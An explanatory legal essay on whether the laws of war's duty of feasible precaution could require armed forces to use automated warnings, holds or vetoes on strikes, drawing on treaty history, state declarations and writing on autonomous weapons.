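# Whether the laws of war's duty of feasible precaution could require machine vetoes

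## The duty of precaution and the kinds of machine check

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, limit what the parties to an armed conflict may do to one another and to people outside the fighting. Their core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1977 a diplomatic conference adopted a further treaty, Additional Protocol I, chiefly for wars between states. Its Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians, several of which require them to do what is "feasible".

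A machine check is any automated test of a planned or ongoing strike for signs that it would hit protected people or objects. It might compare a target's coordinates with recent satellite images, or with the no-strike lists that armed forces keep, and then alert an officer, pause the strike or block it. If such a check is available and has been shown to spare civilians, an attacker who leaves it switched off has arguably not done everything feasible. How far the law supports that conclusion depends first on what Article 57 requires, who must do it, and which states it binds.

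### What Article 57 requires

Paragraph 1 sets a general duty to take "constant care", in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argued that this duty binds on its own, because "military operations" is a wider term than "attacks" and includes troop movements and other activity before any shot is fired. Many people instead treat the paragraph as a preamble, which it resembles. On Quéguiner's reading, the duty plausibly covers compiling target files weeks before a strike, which is when a machine check could first run.

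Paragraph 2 deals with attacks and begins with the duty to verify. Planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, meaning something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. They must also verify that it has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. The duty requires effort but does not guarantee a result. In Quéguiner's account, a state must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available, but it need not own sophisticated reconnaissance systems. A commander in doubt must get more information before attacking, and if time has passed since the planning, someone must update the information. How much doubt should trigger a further check is disputed. The official commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that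 promotes these treaties, calls for more information even when the doubt is slight. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) notes that several writers think this too strict.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics ("means and methods") to avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm, which is the harm that an attack on a lawful target does to civilians around it. These precautions often concern the timing or direction of an attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack bridges in towns lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses.

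Planners must also refrain from any attack likely to cause incidental harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Unlike the related duties, this rule of proportionality is not qualified by feasibility, and the ICRC (2020) called the prohibition absolute in a written submission. Sassòli and Quintin argue that the rule is not a precaution at all, and that the precaution is assessing beforehand whether the harm would be excessive. An argument that feasibility obliges a military to use a machine check therefore has to start from the duties to verify and to choose means and methods, and it applies to proportionality only through that prior assessment.

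Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the incidental harm would be excessive. Quéguiner gives two cases from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. On 14 April, planners who had already struck a convoy several times began to doubt that it was military, since Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to inspect the convoy. When they learned that it mixed military and civilian vehicles, they called off the attacks. In the other case, a pilot had already released his weapon at a radar site when he noticed a church beside it, and he steered the weapon into the woods.

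An attacker must also give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. This warning goes to the people in danger, unlike the warnings a machine check gives the attacker's own staff. Finally, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger, such as transmission lines outside a city rather than the telephone exchange in its centre. All these duties apply to strikes from the air or sea against targets on land.

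### Whom the clauses address

Most rules in the laws of war are addressed to states, and each state must organise its own forces to comply. But under Article 57(2)(a), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" have the duties to verify, to choose means and methods and to refrain from excessive attacks. That means a general and a planning staff in a large operation, and may mean a sergeant in a firefight.

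During the negotiations of 1974–77, Switzerland and Austria were among the delegations that criticised paragraphs 2 and 3 as too vague. A vague duty is hardest on junior officers who have to apply it in minutes. Switzerland attached a reservation to the treaty under which paragraph 2 bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, and withdrew it in 2005.

The clause on cancelling and suspending attacks names nobody, so it applies to the people who carry out an attack as well as those who plan it. Critics objected that every pilot and tank driver would have to weigh proportionality alone in mid-battle, making coordinated operations impossible. Sassòli and Quintin answer from the drafting history. Brazil had wanted to replace "becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", was told that "apparent" was equivalent to "evident", and recorded that it took the word to mean becoming aware.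 They therefore read the clause as requiring a soldier to stop only once he or she knows the attack is unlawful. Careless ignorance falls under the duty to verify. Quéguiner asks for slightly more. In his example, a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver may not assume that headquarters has already taken them into account, and must at least suspend fire until they can leave or someone confirms the order in light of the new facts. It is a separate question whether a machine's objection makes anything "apparent" to anyone.

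Britain stated on ratifying that the clause applies only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel an attack. Sassòli and Quintin accept the practical condition but reject the need for authority. They argue that someone who can stop an attack and knows it to be unlawful must stop it, whatever the regulations say about rank. They add that planners must verify more when the people carrying out the attack can verify less. This matters for long-range strikes, where the crew that launches a missile may never see the building it hits. Each person involved may trust the others to have done their part, but only as long as nothing suggests otherwise. A machine check would be another source of warning signs.

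### What "feasible" means

Article 57 does not define "feasible", so states supplied their own definitions. When Britain signed the Protocol, it declared that the word covered what was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. The last phrase alarmed commentators because it seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones. Britain had added humanitarian considerations to its definition by the time it ratified the Protocol.

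Under the balanced definition, which is now standard, feasible means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria, Canada, France, Germany and several other states made declarations defining it similarly. The same definition appears in the protocols to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. *Principle of precautions*, an entry in the online legal toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites Article 3(4) of the 1980 protocol on mines and booby-traps, Article 1(5) of the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, and Article 3(10) of the mines protocol as amended in 1996.

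A state's declaration does not change a treaty for the other parties. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, distinguishes reservations, which exclude or change a rule's legal effect for the state that makes them, from interpretative declarations, which only clarify how that state reads the rule. The label a state chooses does not determine which kind of statement it has made. She counted nearly 150 declarations on Protocol I by 34 states, and no objections from other parties. Declarations and weapons treaties repeat the same definition of "feasible", which is good evidence of a shared reading.

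The British military manual, which Sassòli and Quintin quote, tells commanders judging whether a precaution is feasible to consider the importance and urgency of the target, the intelligence about it, the weapons available and their accuracy, the weather and terrain, how close civilians are, and the risk to their own troops. The same precaution can therefore be feasible one day but not the next, or for one army but not another.

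The United States prefers "practicable" to "feasible" and judges commanders by a standard of reasonableness. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" demands more, though they concede that practice can hardly show which of the two words customary law follows. The choice of word probably makes no difference for a check that is already installed and runs in seconds, but it would matter for a check that was slow or often made the attacker miss a fleeting target.

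In Quéguiner's reading, a state does not breach Article 57 if its forces gather information in good faith, take every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong building. If they hit it through negligence, the state is responsible. Whether any individual has committed a crime is a separate question.

### States outside the treaty

*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* counts 174 states party to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran are not among them, as confirmed by Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers US, Israel, Iran and the Laws of War* (2026) and Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the war that began in February 2026. The United States signed the Protocol but has never ratified it.

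Customary law still binds these states, because it applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty on the subject. It consists of rules that arise from general practice that states accept as law. Human Rights Watch says the Protocol's provisions generally reflect custom, while Just Security's specialists make the narrower claim that its core provisions on targeting do. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), treats both constant care and the duty to take all feasible precautions as custom in every kind of armed conflict. It traces the idea of precaution to a 1907 convention on naval bombardment, which required a commander shelling military targets in an undefended port to see that the town suffered as little as possible.

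Some of the clauses are better established than others, however. American acceptance is easiest to show for the duties to verify, to choose means and methods, and to cancel or suspend. A US Air Force pamphlet of 1976 contained the wording of all three a year before the conference adopted the treaty, and later American manuals repeat the last two. Israel's manual includes the duty on means and methods.

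Sources disagree on whether the United States accepts the duty of constant care as customary law. Sassòli and Quintin count it among the duty's supporters, citing a State Department lawyer's remarks in 1987 and military manuals. Twelve years after they wrote, Just Security's specialists reported that the duty is not custom under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, though the specialists themselves think it is. The manual is the better guide to the current American position. It is also uncertain whether the duty to choose the least harmful target is custom, since the United States has sometimes included it in manuals and sometimes denied that it is.

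Article 52 of the Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian building such as a school is not in military use. Sassòli and Quintin conclude that this presumption is not part of customary law, but that custom contains no opposite presumption either, so an attacker in real doubt has to find out. An argument that the law obliges the United States to use a machine check should therefore rest on verification, means and methods, and the duty to stop, rather than on this presumption.

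### Two ways civilians die

Attackers sometimes mistake civilian objects for military ones. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a column of Kosovo Albanian refugees, believing it was a military convoy. Outdated records can cause the same mistake, because a building becomes civilian again once the armed forces have left it and show no sign of returning. Just Security's specialists apply that rule to the girls' school in Minab, Iran, a former military facility that a missile hit on the first day of the 2026 war.

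At other times the attacker identifies the target correctly, but civilians nearby die. A British bomb aimed at a bridge in Falluja in 1991 missed and landed in a market. More often the weapon works as intended, but the blast reaches neighboring houses.

The duty to verify is the main guard against attacking the wrong target by mistake. The law relies on proportionality and the choice of means and methods to limit harm near a real target. Verification involves questions of fact, such as whether a building is a clinic, and a person can confirm a machine's answer by looking. Software may be able to estimate how many people are near the target, but deciding whether the expected harm is excessive also requires a judgement that weighs those lives against the military gain.

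Lawyers disagree about who may make that judgement. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that a machine might one day do it as well or better. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make these judgements, and that any software supporting them must leave them able to do so. The disagreement is mostly about weapons that select their own targets. It matters less for a check that can only stop a strike, because people still make every decision to attack.

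### Warning, hold and veto

Suppose planners have listed a warehouse as a weapons store based on last year's photographs, but an aid organisation has since turned it into a clinic. An hour before the strike, a machine check compares the target with images from that morning and detects ambulances, a queue of people and a red crescent on the roof. What happens next depends on the powers its designers gave it.

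If the check can only issue a *warning*, the targeting officer sees a message on screen, for example that the target may be a medical facility. The strike goes ahead on schedule unless someone reads the message, believes it and acts on it, and an officer busy with forty other targets may not.

With a *hold*, the system pauses the strike until a person has looked again and released it. If the officer does nothing, the strike stays paused and the clinic is protected. The officer may see the crescent in the new images and take the warehouse off the list, or may glance at them, see nothing odd and let the strike proceed. The law already expects something similar from people. In Quéguiner's example, an aircrew that finds a protective emblem on its target must suspend the attack, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation before going on.

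A *machine veto* blocks the strike. If the veto is absolute, nobody in the chain of command can send the missile while the machine's finding stands. Other vetoes allow an override, which is a human decision to go ahead despite the finding. A veto with an override can look like a hold on a screen, but an officer who releases a hold is completing a second look that the procedure always required, while an officer who overrides a veto is deciding against a finding that the target is a clinic, and normally has to put their name to that decision.

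Any of these checks can fail in two ways. A missed case is an unlawful or mistaken strike that the check lets through, perhaps because it relied on the same old photographs as the planners. A false alarm stops or pauses a lawful strike, such as one on a weapons store whose roof the enemy has painted with a red crescent. Sassòli and Quintin raise that danger for autonomous weapons, noting that nothing prevents an enemy from faking the signs a machine looks for. A missed case has the same result under every kind of check, but a false alarm does more harm as the machine's power increases. A warning takes a minute of an officer's attention, while an absolute veto means losing the target. The harm also depends on how long the strike can wait. A planned strike on a building can usually wait an hour, but a missile launcher that has just come out of hiding may be gone in ten minutes.

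If the weapons are where the planners thought they were and the clinic is next door, the target is lawful. Article 57 then calls first for changes such as a smaller bomb, another angle of attack or a strike at night, when the patients have gone home. A warning or a hold gives planners a chance to make these changes. An absolute veto blocks the strike at night as well as by day, unless its designers have let planners submit a revised plan.

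## The case that a check which works must be used

Suppose the planners who listed the warehouse had software that could compare the listing with that morning's images in under a minute, and trials had shown that the software catches errors of this kind. They leave it switched off, and the strike destroys the clinic. One can argue under existing law that the planners acted illegally and did not merely do their job badly. The argument can rest on either the duty to verify or the duty on means and methods, and the two versions cover different accidents.

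### Through the duty to verify

1. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. Running the check makes it less likely that the attack will hit a civilian object by mistake.
3. The force has the check and can run it before the attack.
4. Running the check costs little militarily. It causes little delay, loses few targets and puts no troops in danger.
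5. A way of verifying is feasible if the force has it and its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost.
6. Therefore the planners must run the check.

The opening premise restates the treaty duty, which customary law also imposes on states that are not party to the treaty. The premises about what the check does and the burden it imposes are factual. They may hold for a strike planned days ahead but not for one on a fleeting target.

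Most of the legal dispute is about premise 5. Wolf (2025) gives the premise its best support in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, by reading "feasible" as a comparison in which a precaution is feasible when the harm it spares civilians outweighs the time and resources it takes, the risk it adds for troops and the targets it makes the attacker miss. The standard definition gives no method for weighing humanitarian considerations against military ones, and anyone who thinks the law leaves the weighing to the commander will reject this premise first.

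Wolf also argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage of targeting, because otherwise an attacker could lawfully be careless in identifying a target it had carefully chosen. Planners first decide what kinds of people and objects they may lawfully attack, then sort particular people or buildings into targets and non-targets, and finally find the target they chose. In 1999 NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for another, not because anyone had judged the embassy a lawful target. If Wolf is right, a check run an hour before the strike counts as verification even when lawyers approved the target months earlier.

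Software might catch what a trained team misses because teams tend to see what they expect. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies (2023) lists confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs, among the main causes of avoidable civilian deaths. The US Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias and a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. A program that looks only for ambulances and queues of people does not start from the team's assumptions about the target, though it will still repeat the team's mistake if it draws on the same outdated records.

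### Through the choice of means and methods

1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm.
2. A missile with a check built in is a different means from one without it, and a targeting procedure that includes a check is a different method from one that skips it.
3. Planners would expect less incidental harm from the attack that includes the check.
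4. The force has both options, and the one with the check achieves the same military result at little extra cost.
5. Choosing a safer option that is available and about as effective is a feasible precaution.
6. Therefore the attackers must choose the option with the check.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as a means or a method. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013) follows the usual definitions, which treat weapons and weapon systems as means, and tactics, techniques and procedures as methods. Software in a missile's seeker clearly fits the definition of a means. Software at headquarters that compares coordinates with a no-strike list looks more like intelligence work, and it fits more naturally under the duty to verify.

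This duty concerns incidental harm, so it supports using a check that notices people gathering beside a real weapons store. It gives little support for a check that can only confirm what a building is, although the verification argument does support that kind of check.

Both arguments establish a duty to run the check, but they do not yet establish whether its output should be a warning, a hold or a veto. Justifying a hold instead of a warning requires applying the argument again, with the hold as the precaution. Compared with a warning, a hold would save more civilians because a busy officer might miss a message on the screen, but it would delay the strike while somebody looks. That delay hardly matters for a planned strike on a building, so the argument supports a hold there fairly easily.

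This argument makes an absolute veto harder to justify than a hold, which an officer can release after looking again. The veto saves more civilians than a hold only where the officer would have wrongly released the strike, and it also blocks every strike on a lawful target that the officer would have rightly released. The case for a duty therefore weakens as the machine's power over the strike grows, unless there is good evidence that officers reviewing a held strike judge it less accurately than the machine does.

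### From autonomous weapons to human attackers

No author discussed here states either argument in full. Schmitt comes close, but he was writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. His article answered Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on such weapons, and he complained that the report ignored the law's requirement of precautions.

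Schmitt holds that nobody may use an autonomous weapon "in isolation" if outside means would measurably improve identification of the target and are militarily feasible. His example is a drone that could narrow down the enemy's location before the autonomous weapon sets off. Sending the drone would not be feasible if the danger to it outweighed the improvement in identification, if commanders needed it for something more valuable elsewhere, or if it could spare more civilians on another mission. For the same reason, a force with only a few trained analysts to review machine alerts may reasonably keep them for the strikes where they do the most good.

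Schmitt argues that the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less collateral damage, is as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator. He thinks this duty is the key to the whole controversy, though he admits that the word "feasible" leaves it open to interpretation.

These are limits on machines, but the reasoning behind them extends to people. Schmitt argues that the obligations in Article 57, which already bind every attacker, apply fully to autonomous weapons. By the same reasoning, a human planner may not rely on unaided human identification when outside means are feasible and would measurably improve it.

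Older authority supports this duty for human commanders. Wolf quotes a review of NATO's 1999 bombing that a committee wrote for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. Under the quoted passage, commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets during operations." The review is not a judgment, but the passage is plainly about human commanders, and the duty it describes applies when the technical means are available.

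The outside means Schmitt describes are sensors and aircraft that collect more facts, whereas a machine check may only analyze images the planners already have. That difference doesn't seem to matter for warnings, because an officer who overlooked a red crescent in a photograph gains as much from software that points it out as from a second photograph. It is harder to justify a veto this way, because Schmitt's drone only informs the people running the attack, and nothing in his account of verification gives an outside device the power to stop them.

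Arguing against a ban, Schmitt points out that an autonomous weapon might cause less collateral damage than a human-controlled one, and that an attacker may lawfully use the human-controlled weapon "in the absence of" the autonomous one if the attack is proportionate. This suggests that acquiring the safer weapon could make the human-controlled one unlawful in some attacks. Schmitt does not draw that conclusion, but it is a simple form of the means-and-methods argument.

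### Who or what applies the law

Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, proposes that the legal standard for weapons using machine learning should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the best application "humanly possible". He argues that international regulation should focus on the decisions rather than on who or what makes them. His argument offers a reply to a commander who might object that letting software stop a strike hands a human judgement to a machine.

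If a planner with a machine check applies the law better than one without, Jensen's standard favours the planner with the check. But he offers the standard as what the law should be, confines it to weapon systems that use machine learning or artificial intelligence, and aims to show that autonomous weapons can be lawful. He does not argue that a force attacking with ordinary weapons must add software to its procedures.

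In his clause-by-clause reading of Article 57, Jensen does insist on one kind of machine restraint. He argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on evidence from outside or from its own sensors, and that reviewers should test for this before a force uses the weapon. He accepts that some attacks cannot be called back, and cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem to the catapult. That limit comes from the weapons rather than the law, so a missile that could recognize a hospital in its last seconds of flight would allow attacks to be cancelled later, whether the attacker was human or autonomous.

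Jensen also uses an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof that weakens the commander's objection. Fighter pilots routinely attack through cloud without ever seeing the target. They rely on headquarters to have validated the target, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and on the guidance system to steer it to the right place. If a pilot may lawfully attack on the basis of a machine's information, it is hard to see why it should be improper to call off an attack on the same basis.

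Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, set out the US position at an Israeli military law conference in May 2019. He said there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system." The treaties, he said, aim to ensure distinction between civilians and fighters, proportionality and feasible precautions. Human control can be useful for those purposes but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself." A government that holds this view cannot easily object to a machine veto just because it takes control away from an officer. It would have to show that the veto makes compliance worse or is too burdensome. However, Ney was defending new technology against stigma. He said it could greatly improve compliance but stopped well short of saying that anyone must use it.

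Other governments give human control more weight. According to Jensen, Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. A machine veto neither selects nor engages targets, so even their view allows one.

### Two designs

Engineers and ethicists have proposed machines that can refuse to attack, and the proposals differ greatly in how much law the machine must handle. The more ambitious proposal is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe it as the most advanced prototype of what they call maximally-just autonomy.

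1. The robot's tactical reasoning system generates a proposed lethal action.
2. The governor assembles the constraints that apply. Engineers have written these from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, in a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.
3. A component called the constraint interpreter reasons about the proposed action in light of those constraints.
4. The robot may go ahead only with behaviour that the governor finds permissible.

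The governor therefore has to reason about the full range of what is permissible, including proportionality. In 2018, Galliott and Scholz doubted that this was achievable soon. They warned that such a system would need extensive engineering and would have to resolve conflicts between values by "potentially imperfect machine logic", which could introduce fatal errors. They also noted that a maximally-just machine could be guided toward lethal action that its designers consider obligatory, as well as away from forbidden action.

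Their own proposal, minimally-just AI, leaves all of that out. It is a weapon with a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit.

1. People choose the target through the normal targeting process and pass the data to the weapon.
2. As the weapon approaches, it examines the area that the attack will affect.
3. It looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, for protected places, and for signs of surrender, including electronic beacons. Designers could load the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites in advance.
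4. If it detects something on the list that the planners did not expect, it abandons the target order and follows a preset failsafe.
5. It keeps a log for later review.

Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to respond only to "unexpected" protected objects, meaning those the targeting process had not already considered. If planners know that a red crescent marks the roof and have concluded that the enemy painted it there to deceive them, the weapon continues its attack. In effect, people can override the veto before launch, but only for what they have foreseen. This preserves deliberate human judgements and limits the veto to surprises, where the planners' knowledge is weakest. It also means that the veto will not stop an attack on a real clinic that planners have wrongly dismissed.

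At the warehouse, a weapon with minimally-just AI would abort when it detected the unexpected crescent, without assessing military advantage. If the clinic were next door to a real weapons store, an ethical governor would try to decide whether the expected harm to patients was excessive, while the minimally-just weapon would follow whatever rule its designers had set for protected objects inside the blast area. It would not stop for a house full of civilians that had no emblem and was not on the list.

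Galliott and Scholz call their proposal a moral imperative. They argue that much of it could be built with existing technology, but that the maximal version is a distant hope and goes beyond what morality demands. They say that adding the software to a weapon would trigger a weapons review, and suggest that the ability to recognize protected objects and avoid attacking them might become a recommended standard in such reviews. They want states to share code and training images, partly so that poorer armed forces could afford the software. Many more forces would then have the check, as the argument for a duty to use it assumes. Galliott and Scholz do not claim that Article 57 already requires any of this.

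### Why stopping differs from striking

Galliott and Scholz describe their device as an elementary "suppressor of human-generated lethal action." A device that can only stop a strike adds no new targets, and at worst it lets through an attack that people had already decided to make. This asymmetry argument is the main reason for thinking that a machine veto is less risky than an autonomous weapon.

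Suppose planners propose n strikes with expected civilian harms h₁, h₂, … hₙ, and the check lets them through with probabilities q₁, q₂, … qₙ. Without the check, the total expected harm is h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ. With it, the total is q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ, which cannot be larger because no probability is greater than 1.

This proves less than it appears to, because a device that stopped one strike in ten at random would pass the same test. The argument for a duty works only if the check stops mistaken strikes at a much higher rate than lawful ones. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes, 20 of which would hit civilian sites by mistake. The check stops 15 of those 20, along with 49 (5%) of the 980 lawful strikes. If the check only holds strikes for review, officers take a second look at 64 strikes and could prevent the 15 mistaken ones. If it vetoes strikes absolutely, the force prevents all 15 but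 loses 49 lawful attacks.

The algebra also assumes that planners keep proposing the same strikes, but planners who trust the check to catch errors may take less care to avoid them. Vestner's chapter *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) lists over-reliance on machines among the main difficulties of military AI. In the example above, the check catches three quarters of mistakes, so planners would have to make four times as many, 80 instead of 20, before as many got through as with no check. If the check caught only a fifth, a rise from 20 mistakes to 25 would be enough to cancel its benefit.

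Stopping a strike can also lead to deaths. A missile launcher spared by a false alarm may later fire on a city, or the commander may replace the blocked attack with a cruder one. The asymmetry argument leaves out these effects because it counts only the harm from the strikes on the original list.

The asymmetry is also legal. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stress that the laws of war permit force against lawful targets but do not oblige anyone to use it. An attacker who holds back from a lawful strike because of a false alarm may lose a battle but breaches no rule on targeting, whereas a missed case can be a breach. A force therefore has good legal reason to accept some false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases, although it can still argue that a check is not "feasible" if its false alarms do too much military harm.

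Shany and Shereshevsky make the point to oppose autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law better than people do. Such weapons would apply force to the full extent the law allows, whereas a soldier can choose to spare someone the law would let him kill. That freedom to refrain is central to their idea of human dignity. A soldier subject to a machine veto could still hold fire. The veto restricts only the freedom to attack, which their argument is not meant to protect.

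### A standard that rises with technology

What is feasible depends partly on the tools a force has. When Article 57 was adopted in 1977, nobody could compare a target with an image taken an hour earlier in the time it takes to read a message. A force that can do so today can take more precautions, so its duty is arguably greater, even though the text of the article has not changed. Lawyers have had the same argument about precision-guided weapons.

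Wolf treats the choice of a method for sorting targets from non-targets as itself a precaution. In his example, a force can use a slow method that relies on people or a faster one in which AI supports them. If the human method mistakes fewer civilians for targets, choosing it is a possible precaution, and whether the law requires it depends on how much the slower pace would hurt the force militarily. Wolf adds that AI is not inherently more prone to these mistakes. By the same reasoning, if adding software reduces these errors, then adding it is the precaution.

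He also quantifies the benefit. Suppose a precaution halves the rate at which a force wrongly classifies civilians as targets. If the rate was two in ten, the precaution prevents 100 errors for every 1,000 proposed targets. If it was one in a hundred, it prevents five. Better technology makes checks cheaper and more accurate, which strengthens the duty, but it also improves the targeting process, which leaves fewer errors for the check to prevent. On this reasoning, the duty is strongest for forces whose targeting is most prone to error, and they may be the least likely to have a good check.

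Wolf concludes that precautions built into AI targeting systems, in addition to the human operator, are possible and sometimes necessary to comply with the law. He writes about forces that already use AI to propose targets, where a person reviews the machine's suggestions and tries to catch civilians it has misclassified. Wolf measures success by the share of wrongful targets that the reviewer catches. That measure works equally well when the roles are reversed and a machine checks human targeting.

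Vestner expects the meaning of "feasible" to become more exact. Software needs numbers, so forces that use it must state how likely a precaution is to prevent harm and what burden it will impose. In his example, a force sets a threshold of 20%. A precaution less likely than that to prevent harm might then count as not feasible if it would also seriously hamper the operation. Vestner adds that such figures could spread to operations without AI, because using one set of definitions is simpler for an army, and that allies may come to share them. He does not say that anyone must use AI. But a force that had written down its threshold would find it awkward to explain why it ignored a check that easily met the threshold and imposed little burden.

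American practice already includes something like a machine hold. Before a strike, staff use software and standard tables to estimate the harm to nearby people and buildings. Schmitt explains that the higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. A calculation can therefore delay a strike until a more senior officer has reviewed it. But Schmitt describes the procedure as policy, and states can adopt a useful procedure without believing that the law requires it.

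The duty described so far applies only to a force that already has the check, which gives states a reason not to buy one. Margulies partly answers this problem by placing an obligation on the state, based on the duty of constant care. He accepts that a planner who has only blurry video because of a bungled supply chain has usually broken no rule, since nobody can overhaul an army's logistics while planning an attack. But the state could have fixed the supply chain. He argues that because the treaty requires "constant" care, the duty applies at every level and at all times, and that existing law already obliges states to make systematic efforts to reduce civilian harm, including by giving planners access to better technology such as AI.

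This is the closest any of these authors comes to a duty to acquire the tools, but it is still far from a duty to install a veto. Margulies calls the good-faith standard for such efforts relaxed, and says its requirements will vary widely with a state's capabilities and resources. The argument is weakest against the United States, which has perhaps the greatest means to act on it, because the United States denies that constant care is customary law.

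### What states and the Red Cross have said

A limited search found no statement by any state or by the ICRC that armed forces must use AI tools once they have them, though a fuller search of military manuals and diplomatic papers might find one. The statements found either set conditions on the use of AI or defend the freedom to use it. For example, the ICRC insists that software leave combatants able to make their own legal judgements, while Ney's speech defends the freedom to use AI.

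There is also no agreement that such tools have helped so far. *Algorithms of war*, by the ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023), sets out to examine critically the benefits that others claim for civilians. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, acknowledges that certain states assert such benefits, but argues that AI has so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined gains should not outweigh harm already done.

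People who are more hopeful about AI tend to have in mind tools that warn rather than veto. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict suggests that AI could improve armed forces' records on civilian casualties, while agreeing that people should remain accountable. The tools in that article give targeting officers better data and leave the decision with them. Even these modest tools may be scarce. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* sees great potential in AI for sparing civilians, but regrets that governments have preferred to spend on faster and more precise targeting.

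## The case that the law leaves the choice of tools to commanders

If neither states nor the Red Cross has said that armed forces must use machine vetoes, the simplest explanation is that the law does not require them. Article 57 requires care but does not specify equipment. A commander may verify a target with a drone, a satellite photograph, an informant or a soldier with binoculars. On this view, choosing the tools is part of the commander's decision, and the legal test is whether the commander took as much care as a reasonable officer would have with the same information and time.

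The view also has a practical justification, because treaty negotiators cannot know which tool will work where. A check that does well on satellite images of desert towns may be useless under a forest canopy, where an officer who knows the district would do better. If the law made the check compulsory, officers would have to run it in both places, and some would treat the lack of a warning as proof that they had been careful enough.

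Planners who leave the check off and do nothing else to confirm that the warehouse is still a weapons store have broken the law, because they failed to verify the target. They would have complied, even with the check off, if they had sent a drone to look.

At least one military manual, Australia's of 1994, calls the choice of weapon "a command decision". Under the manual, which Quéguiner quotes, commanders who have guided weapons need not prefer them to conventional ones, even where the conventional ones may cause collateral damage.

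### Guided bombs and Rule 8

The closest precedent is a long argument about precision-guided weapons. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, describe how quickly these weapons spread. In the Second World War, about half the bombs from a B-17 landed more than 3,300 feet from the aiming point, and an air force needed some 9,000 bombs to be fairly sure of destroying one small target. By the Vietnam War, a single aircraft with laser-guided bombs could destroy such a target in one attack. Guided munitions accounted for 8.8% of attacks in the American-led air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, 65% in the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, and 68% in Iraq in 2003.

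Once air forces could hit a single building, critics asked why they still dropped unguided bombs near people's homes. Sassòli and Quintin cite two examples. After the Gulf War, Human Rights Watch argued for a duty to use guided munitions in urban areas, and in 2000 Stuart Belt argued that the Kosovo campaign had shown such a duty emerging in customary law. Most writers disagreed. Danielle Infeld wrote in 1992 that nothing in the law of war regulates which weapon an attacker must use against a particular target, as long as the attack is proportionate. (Markham and Schmitt count Infeld among the supporters of a duty, but the passage that Quéguiner quotes plainly denies one.)

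Experts convened by a Harvard research programme reached a compromise in HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009). Rule 8 begins: "There is no specific obligation on Belligerent Parties to use precision guided weapons." It adds that in some situations attackers cannot obey the ban on indiscriminate attacks, or meet their duty to avoid or minimize collateral damage, without such weapons.

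Suppose an air force wants to destroy a barracks. If the barracks stands alone in the desert, the first half of Rule 8 applies, and the commander may use unguided bombs. If it stands between two apartment blocks, unguided bombs would probably hit the apartments. A commander who has guided bombs to spare must then use them or call off the attack, although no legal rule mentions guided bombs.

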